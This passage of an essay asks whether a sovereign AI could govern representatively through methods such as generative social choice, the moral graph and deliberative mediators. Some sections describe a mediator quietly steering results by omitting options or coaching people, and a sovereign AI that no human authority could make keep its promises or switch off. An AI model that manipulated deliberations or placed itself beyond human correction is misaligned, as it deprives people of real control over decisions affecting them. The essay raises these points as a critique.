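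The proof assumes perfect answers, which no model gives. When Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict ratings on a seven-point scale, it was off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, it ranked them correctly 87% of the time. It was worse at finding people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers used a separate program to group people with similar views, then had GPT-4o write a statement each group could accept.

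A model also can't read millions of opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can read only an eighth of the population's opinions at a time, the number of questions it needs grows exponentially for some hypothetical populations with wildly irregular preferences. If real opinions have more structure, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

In August 2024, 100 Americans took part in a trial of the process on abortion policy. It produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated all five. Each statement was matched to 20 people, and 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Simply asking GPT-4o for five statements led 78 to say the same, so most of this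 success came from the language model and not from the process with the guarantee.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, describe the original system as largely a proof of concept. Their version limits the total number of words in the slate and gives each view space in proportion to its support. They also prove a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's predictions get worse, instead of failing at the first error.

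For the three blocs, a slate of three policies would list P twice and R once, which accurately reflects what each bloc wants most. If the slate has room for only one policy, the process picks R, because R gives the least satisfied bloc the most. This is Rawls's maximin rule, and it needs the same comparisons between people, since the process treats "excellent" as meaning the same thing to everyone. The guarantee is much weaker than this rule and would allow P, Q or R, because with only one policy on the slate, a valid complaint must come from all three blocs at once. The guarantee protects minorities by giving them a separate statement, which a ruler choosing one policy for everyone cannot do.

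### The moral graph

People who take opposing positions on an issue may hold values that conflict less. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a way to collect those values. Their organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, treats a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing because paying attention to it is part of living well. If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, looking for somewhere intimate enough for a real conversation would count as a value, but checking that the restaurant is open would not.

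A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question. If someone replies with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices the person has made and what they paid attention to. It summarises the answers on a "values card", which the person can edit.

GPT-4, the OpenAI language model behind the chatbot, also writes short stories about someone who has replaced one value with another. Participants say whether the character has become wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and labels it with the situation in which it applies. The values and arrows form a network called the moral graph.

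The system finds the wisest values using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows point to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose people judge value A wiser than both B and C, and judge D wiser than A. D ranks first, even though it has only one arrow pointing to it and A has two, because A passes most of its score on to D.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values joined by 100 arrows, with only one small circle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value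 didn't win. In about 4% of cases, a conflict between two values persisted and the system made no recommendation.

The researchers also report that the graph can identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. A value called "Informed Autonomy", from a participant who had considered having an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The example is encouraging, but one value is weak evidence for such a large claim.

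Like CEV, the moral graph looks for what people would value after learning more. Its advantage is that people themselves judge each small step of that learning. But they judge it from a story that the model wrote to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so they may approve a step because the story is well written. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result.

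The question they asked was also easier than the one a ruler would face. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal can still agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl find someone wise to talk to. A sovereign AI would also have to settle the law. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach isn't well suited to situations where one side can gain only if the other loses, and the choice among P, Q and R is one such situation.

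*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) includes the moral graph in a wider plan to align both AI systems and institutions with people's values.

### Public input at AI companies

In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public used Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic put the principles with broad support across different groups into a "constitution". A language model then used the constitution to judge pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained the chatbot on those judgments.

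Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the principles this produced, which included that the AI should always do the right thing, be fun, and not give advice. They have a rival method to promote, but the examples support their criticism. Almost everyone can vote for "the right thing", but the model then has to interpret the phrase.

In the same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. According to *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, people in one experiment discussed gender bias in image generators and voted on improvements. They felt their contributions were meaningful, particularly under quadratic voting with equal voting power. Quadratic voting uses credits in proportion to the square of the number of votes cast on a question, so three votes on one question use as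 many credits as one vote on each of nine. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared many unspoken assumptions, and suggested that better forms of participation may come from outside the technology industry.

Boehmer and colleagues note that the United Nations has also used Remesh, a system similar to Polis, in peacebuilding. In all of these cases an existing institution asked for people's views and then decided what to do with them, whereas a sovereign AI would have to turn the views into decisions itself.

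### Agreement on words and agreement on action

All three blocs could endorse the statement "The AI should leave nobody worse off than today". P, Q and R all satisfy it, so agreeing on it would not settle which policy to choose. Aiming for high approval pushes a mediator toward such statements. Tessler and colleagues found the mediator's statements informative in groups of five, but in 2026 they warned that larger groups might get short, bland ones.

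In their 2026 account, "common ground" means claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. The machine could also write that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give people a clear agenda for a later vote or negotiation. This is a good use of a mediator, but the vote or negotiation, not the mediator, then decides between P and Q.

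Discussion can sometimes settle the details too. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other members of the public helped redesign the system that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Many rounds of comments led to a formula with ten variables, which a computer could apply to every patient. That is much closer to governing than a paragraph of shared opinions. However, the process took 20 years and covered a single question on which nearly everyone shared the goal of saving lives fairly.

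Some critics think the search for consensus is a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the machine's procedure a very controlled form of deliberation because participants cannot interact directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, a BLOG@CACM commentary on the 2024 study, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Tessler and colleagues accept that the machine does little to build trust or empathy between participants, though people who write in private may feel freer to say what they think.

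### Steering by the mediator

A mediator can influence the result without lying, by leaving out a statement. In the simulated election, P wins if the mediator writes statements in favour of P, Q and R. If it never writes one in favour of P, Q beats R by two blocs to one. The voting rule counts every ranking correctly in both cases, and participants who see only the winners may never learn that P was missing.

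Tessler and colleagues tested for bias in the citizens' assembly by checking whether people moved towards "agree" more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link, which makes crude bias less likely. But the test measured only which side the statements favoured, so it would not detect a mediator that moved people by choosing which arguments to include.

Other experiments suggest that an AI's effect depends on what it is asked to do. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an assistant that suggested how to rephrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. However, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that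 conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which shows that an AI can change people's minds when it argues for something. Tessler and colleagues cite this result as a way to counter misinformation during a deliberation, but warn that one-to-one coaching carries a risk of manipulation.

An AI that helps with wording therefore seems fairly safe, while one that also supplies the facts and coaches people individually has much more power over what they conclude. A sovereign AI would probably do all three, and it would have a stake in the result because the discussion would decide what it should do.

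Researchers have suggested several checks. Tessler and colleagues would show participants how the machine expects them to rank each statement, so they can correct it. Fish and colleagues would let people vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the AI's slate, and adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gives a large enough group a valid complaint. Voting on participants' statements is a strong check on missing options, since anybody can add one, but it doesn't help if the AI has already persuaded people not to want the missing option.

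The designers of the process also influence the result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that every explicit method of combining opinions enforces a particular account of representation. The Schulze method would give the three blocs P, while generative social choice would give them R, even if both models predicted everyone's views perfectly.

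### Who takes part

Two hundred people can represent Britain's main opinions quite well, but not its rare needs. If one person in a thousand depends on a particular medicine, there is an 82% chance (0.999^200) that a random sample of 200 includes none of them. Fish and colleagues can use the same sample size for a population of any size because their guarantee covers only groups large enough to deserve a whole statement.

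To include more people, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking a summary of a thousand opinions. But layers can distort the result. If each level followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 people could decide the outcome, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Critiques would make this less likely, but the organisers would still have to assign seats carefully.

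People also have limited time. If each question takes 15 minutes, someone who gives an hour a week can help settle about 200 questions a year, while an AI that governed the world would face far more than that every day. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants otherwise have to keep reading, writing and returning to the discussion. This would let everyone take part in every decision, at least in name. But it shares a drawback with the profiles Goertzel and Pitt suggested, which is that a machine's guess replaces a person's actual agreement.

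The guesses may also be less accurate for some people. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or in other languages. In a simulated election, a bad guess has much the same effect as a misread ballot, and the same people would lose out every time.

### Deciding when people still disagree

After mediation, more than 60% of the groups in the set that reached 38.6% unanimity still had people on both sides. Each group had about five people from one country discussing a single question, with nothing at stake. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the result affected real policy, and the machine treats participants' opinions as sincere.

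A governing AI can't always wait for agreement, because doing nothing is also a decision. It needs a rule for ending a discussion, and that rule affects what people will accept during it. If the AI acts only on a consensus, anyone who prefers the present arrangement can keep it by refusing to agree. If it holds a vote when talks fail, blocs 1 and 2 can hold out for P, as they could in davidad's final vote.

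Mediation could still help before that point. A model that has read everyone's reasons might find a blend that all three blocs prefer to Q, and the AI could propose it without deciding whose losses matter more. None of these studies tested whether a mediator can find such policies, because participants rated statements and did not experience the results.

Tessler and colleagues want the AI's statements to remain proposals that people can revise, approve or reject, not binding policy. That safeguard works when a parliament or town council can ignore the AI's advice. A sovereign AI could hold the same discussions and promise to respect a rejection, but no human authority could make it keep that promise.

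## The dispute over whether a formula can make one ruler representative

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill rejected a common saying of his time, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He argued that people with no say in their own affairs have little reason to think about them and eventually lose the ability to manage them. He made this argument even after granting the despot much of what designers hope for in a sovereign AI, including good intentions and detailed knowledge of every district.

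He also considered a milder despot who allows a free press and open debate. Sooner or later, most people will oppose something this despot wants to do. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional monarch. Otherwise, he has to suppress the people or live in permanent conflict with them. An AI that promises to respect a public rejection would face the same choice.

A ruler can also make good decisions without having the right to make them. Suppose a stranger takes over your bank account, pays your bills on time, and invests your savings better than you would. You would be richer, but still entitled to have your account back. The philosopher A. John Simmons similarly distinguishes a justified state, which is better than having no state, from a legitimate one, which has a right to rule the particular people it governs. A good aggregation rule might justify an AI's decisions, but that alone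 would not give the AI a right to rule.

The objection also concerns adding up benefits across different people. Someone may reasonably accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning to a whole society. Under P, blocs 1 and 2 gain 19 points between them, but bloc 3 gains nothing to compensate its members for missing out on Q or R. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes rights as claims that individuals hold against the group and that resist this kind of adding up. He also suspects an AI that maximises a total will be easier to build than one that reliably respects rights, because reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward. Designers might therefore choose a sum because it suits their training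 methods.

People living under a sovereign AI would also lose much of their power to object. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes present society as a delicate balance in which most people contribute a lot to the economy and can withdraw from important systems if someone threatens their political power. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to listen to them. An AI that needed none of them might still follow a fair formula, but people would have no way to make it keep doing so.

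### Elections and predicted consent

Defenders of a formula can reply that elections have many of the same faults. Hardly anyone agreed to the electoral system they live under. A ballot every few years reveals little about what a voter wants, and the losers have to obey a government they voted against. If elections can make a government representative despite these faults, a rule that takes account of everyone's values on every question should make a ruler more representative.

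*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) proposes such a standard. It defines "deep democracy" as any process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", so even a small change in what one person cares about could affect the result. A commenter asked how this would work if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature, and the rest cared about neither. The answer was that the 1% would slightly reduce how much nature the AI spread, or might persuade the 49% to spread plants without animals that can suffer. A majority vote between the two groups would ignore the 1%.

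This is a good reply to the charge that a formula must represent people worse than an election does. But elections do more than find out what people want. Suppose a pollster has correctly predicted every election for a century, and parliament cancels the next one and seats the predicted winners. Most people would object even if the prediction were right. Voters could no longer prove the pollster wrong, and there would be no campaign to change anyone's mind. The winners would owe their seats to the pollster. They would also lack the permission to govern for a limited time that voters give the winners of an election.

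The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in the 1970s, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know what it was worth, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle a buyer to the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

Predicted consent does count in some cases. Surgeons operate on unconscious strangers because almost everyone would want them to, but they rely on this prediction only because they cannot ask. If the patient is awake, they have to ask, however sure they are of the answer. Some Jehovah's Witnesses carry a card refusing blood transfusions. A doctor may believe that the patient would accept blood after learning more and thinking for longer, but in many countries the doctor must still respect the card. Coherent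 extrapolated volition (CEV) likewise relies on predicting what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer.

Predicted consent therefore seems acceptable for details that nobody has time to consider, provided that people have actually agreed to delegate them and can change their minds. Even a method that predicted 99% of people correctly would be wrong about 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion, and they would need some way to correct it.

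Later approval is also weak evidence of consent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive ones. If an AI had run the schools for thirty years, many adults might approve of it partly because of what it had taught them.

Hypothetical agreement is more useful as a test of whether terms are fair. Gabriel considers what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which in Gabriel's version also hides their moral beliefs. He expects them to want AI that is safe and avoids actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they might want to protect the worst-off and keep opportunities for human control, since they would still know they had lives of their own to lead. If he is right about human control, a sovereign AI fails the test, whatever formula it follows.

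### Fair principles and agreed norms

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that designers should look for fair principles rather than true values. Even if designers discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't convince everyone of it, because reasonable people disagree about morality and evidence doesn't settle their disagreements. Building the theory into a powerful AI would impose it on people who disagreed, and could lead to domination. He suggests looking for principles that people can accept for different reasons. One person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because such rights have a good record of preventing harm.

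Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, but the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things. They would forbid an AI from torturing anyone, but they wouldn't determine whether it should choose P, Q or R. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including justice and privacy. The documents differed on what these principles meant, and they under-represented Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia.

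Voting could supply some of the authority that hypothetical agreement lacks. Gabriel argues that a democratic process can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, and that AI making national or international decisions may need this endorsement. He recognises that people would first have to decide who votes and how. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises a later argument by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that the principles should suit the context, prioritise fair outcomes, and come from procedures that include the stakeholders. This gives participation a larger role, but somebody still has to choose the participants and the procedure.

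*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against seeking one goal for all AI systems to share. Instead, people would agree on separate norms for each role an AI performs, such as tutor or translator. The paper argues that current training already works more like this than its developers suggest, because the people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it serves their own interests. Adding up those interests could give the wrong result. For example, if most users would enjoy a model that copies copyrighted stories, the sum would favour copying, but the norms for the role might let copyright holders veto it.

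The paper also questions whether anyone could calculate the best plan for everybody, and whether rival developers would all agree to serve humanity's total preferences. It describes agreed norms as more realistic because people with different interests can each have a reason to accept them. Such norms work well for a translator, since people who disagree about religion can still agree on what makes a translation accurate. Agreeing on norms for a ruler is much harder, because they would amount to a constitution and the three blocs would want different ones.

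### Societies that never agree

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal for an AI to discover. They argue that CEV wrongly treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. In a story from Yudkowsky's paper, religious fundamentalists who have almost finished building a superintelligence imagine that an atheist had built it instead, and both sides eventually agree not to impose their own morality. Leibo and colleagues respond that no single way of reasoning persuades everyone.

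The criticism is slightly unfair, because Yudkowsky allowed for wishes that never converge. It is more persuasive against the hope that enough wishes would converge for an AI to govern by them.

Leibo and colleagues think that societies whose members disagree about fundamental values hold together because they have ways to handle conflict, such as courts, legislatures and shared norms. Any decision about a shared AI will create winners and losers, so a society has to find a large enough group of winners and also keep the losers involved. Under P, bloc 3 would have little reason to stay involved, however carefully the AI had counted the bloc's preferences.

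Stability isn't enough either, because a society can manage its conflicts smoothly while treating some of its members terribly. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that many people once considered slavery appropriate. Courts help settle disputes with a government partly because the government doesn't fully control them, but a sovereign AI would judge any dispute about its own conduct.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe in more detail how people could control an AI. They treat a deployed system as a social choice function, which takes people's preferences and picks one outcome. For each request, the AI takes the stated preferences of all the stakeholders as input and gives one answer. Developers can then test the AI the way theorists test voting rules.

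A test called participation requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. It is more useful than requiring only that an AI treat everyone alike, because an AI that ignores everybody would meet that requirement. No complex AI will pass the participation test every time, so testers could count how often it fails. They could also compare the answer it gives after consulting the stakeholders with the one it gives when it ignores them all. If the stakeholders prefer the second answer, consulting them has made the result worse.

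Bachmann and colleagues also consider fairness over time. On one standard they discuss, a group that makes up a third of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least a third of the decisions. Suppose the three blocs face thirty decisions like the one among P, Q and R. Majority voting would pick P every time, and bloc 3 would get nothing. If the blocs took turns and each decided ten times, they would pick P twenty times and R ten times. Bloc 3 would then average 1.7, which is better than nothing but much less than the 4 it would get if the AI always chose the compromise, Q.

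They also want collective input throughout development, including on the choice of training data, the system's objectives, and whether it is ready to deploy. The earliest decision is whether anyone should build the system at all. For a sovereign AI this would be the most important decision, because people could vote no, and a vote to allow it would be actual permission.

After launch, people would have much less control. Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer as a stakeholder because the developer ultimately decides how the system turns preferences into answers. A sovereign AI would take over that role, and people could only submit their preferences to it. The paper suggests that a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, should settle how much weight each group gets. The paper leaves open who the stakeholders are, so somebody would have to decide that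 before the council could meet.

### Choosing the rule that chooses

The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings noticed this difficulty in the 1950s, when he wrote that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. Somebody must also decide how much weight each person gets and which voting rule to use. If the people vote on which rule to use, they need a rule for that vote, and then another rule for choosing that one.

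Adding levels doesn't help the three blocs. Suppose they must choose among majority voting, which leads to P; Nash's bargaining formula, which leads to Q; and maximin, which leads to R. If each bloc judges a rule only by its result, it values the rule exactly as much as the policy the rule selects. Each rule, when used to choose among the three, therefore selects itself, and the same disagreement recurs at every further level.

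Looking for a rule that would choose itself doesn't settle the choice in this case, because all three rules would. Requiring a rule to choose itself in every case is too strict. The economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that use only rankings, treat all options alike, and pick any option that everyone ranks first, only a dictatorship can meet this requirement.

People may find it easier to agree on a rule if they don't know which side they will be on when it is used, as James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued about constitutions in 1962. If each of the three blocs expected to be in each position equally often, it would prefer P, as Harsanyi's impartial observer did, and all three could accept majority voting. But a permanent minority knows that it will usually lose, and many of the deepest disagreements a sovereign AI would face already exist, so people already know which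 side they are on.

If one group asks for more than an equal share, every other group can do the same. This makes equal weights a focal point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to. The designers still have to decide what to make equal, since equal votes select P, while equal 0-to-1 scales can select Q.

They also have to decide who is included. In the discussion of John's proposal, one commenter argued that a rule covering every creature with good or bad experiences would have to include insects and perhaps nematodes, which are tiny worms. Human interests would then barely affect the total. A defender of deep democracy answered that people would have to argue politically over who becomes a member, and could then vote to include others. That is probably how it would happen, but animals would depend on the first members' goodwill, as they do under CEV.

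Equal weights don't settle the starting point for a bargain either. Another participant, who had tried Nash bargaining in a model parliament of moral views, gave an example with one view that counts suffering everywhere and another that counts only what happens nearby. The table shows each option's gains measured from two starting points.

| Starting point | Gains under A | Product for A | Gains under B | Product for B |
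|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's present course | 2 and 10 | 20 | 4 and 6 | 24 |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

Nash's formula picks B from the first starting point and A from the second, although both views always have equal weight.

Existing constitutions had the same problem at the start, but an unfair start is less serious when people can correct it later. The US constitution, drafted in 1787, could come into force with the approval of nine of the thirteen states, although the law at the time required all thirteen to approve such changes. Enslaved people and nearly all women had no vote on it. Later generations amended it to abolish slavery and widen the right to vote, which gave it a better claim to represent the people it governed.

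Time limits and review votes are meant to give people that chance under an AI, but they work only if the designers also choose a sensible default. If P continues until a majority rejects it, blocs 1 and 2 can keep it forever. If P ends unless all three blocs renew it, bloc 3 loses nothing by refusing, because P and the status quo are both worth zero to it. By threatening to refuse, bloc 3 would be in a strong position to demand Q or R. The weighted majority vote in davidad's design would not give it that power.

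Someone must also be able to enforce the result of a review. A vote is only advice unless people can reliably switch the AI off afterwards. If they can, they have authority over it and it is no longer sovereign, just as Mill's despot stops being a despot by giving way. Voters in several twentieth-century democracies elected leaders who then destroyed those democracies. Germany became a democracy again after losing a war, but if a single superintelligence governed the world, there would be no other countries to defeat it.

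### Why a builder would share control

Whoever builds the AI also needs a reason to adopt a rule that dilutes their own values. John suggests that builders may object on principle to imposing their values on everyone else. They may also see that if everybody tried to do so, they would end up in a destructive race. Under deep democracy the outcome is the same whoever finishes first, so nobody gains by winning the race.

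A critic replied that each builder would still do best by giving the AI their own values, whatever the others did. John's argument about races works only if all the builders have made a commitment they can't abandon after winning.

Equality and self-interest can favor very different divisions of the future. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 30% chance of winning a race that would destroy a fifth of everything the winner could have gained. If the company values the future in proportion to its share, it expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the total from racing, so it should accept any deal that gives it more. If everyone on Earth had an equal share, the company's 5,000 staff and investors would together get about 0.00006%. Every company would do better than racing if each got a share equal to its chance of winning, but that deal would leave nothing for the rest of humanity.

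The company might accept an equal share if having more would add little for its members, as with the people who have twelve stars each. Unusual values can also give someone a reason to share. Suppose a person thinks one use of matter is 10²⁰ times as valuable as anything other people would choose. A guaranteed thousandth of all resources is then far better for that person than a future in which nobody values that use. A defender of deep democracy made this argument but admitted that a very powerful person might prefer to gamble on becoming dictator. The risk of a destructive race, or of others cutting them out as punishment, might still deter them.

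One commenter thought that an AI with his own values would treat people, animals and digital minds better than one based on an average of everyone's present values. He also pointed out that anyone who chooses deep democracy is acting on their own values. The defender agreed that the choice isn't neutral but argued that a large majority would prefer deep democracy to the likely alternative. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. The commenter may well be as kind as he thinks, but other people would have to take his word for it, and many would-be rulers would make the same claim.

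The critic also doubted that companies would choose one set of values for the world. They usually adapt a general model for many customers, who mostly want it to follow instructions and would stop using one that pursued its own moral vision. That argument fits today's industry better than it fits a monopoly or a single state project, where a few people might face the choice.

The critic argued that even then, the builders could decline to rule. If it is illegitimate for a builder to impose personal values through an all-powerful AI, it may also be illegitimate to impose a democratic formula through one. The critic preferred to leave more decisions to trade, and to redistribute wealth so that poor people's wishes counted too. The defender agreed that trade can take account of people's values in great detail, especially if people start with roughly equal wealth. There would then be no single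 ruler to make representative, but some government would still have to redistribute the wealth and protect people who had nothing to trade.
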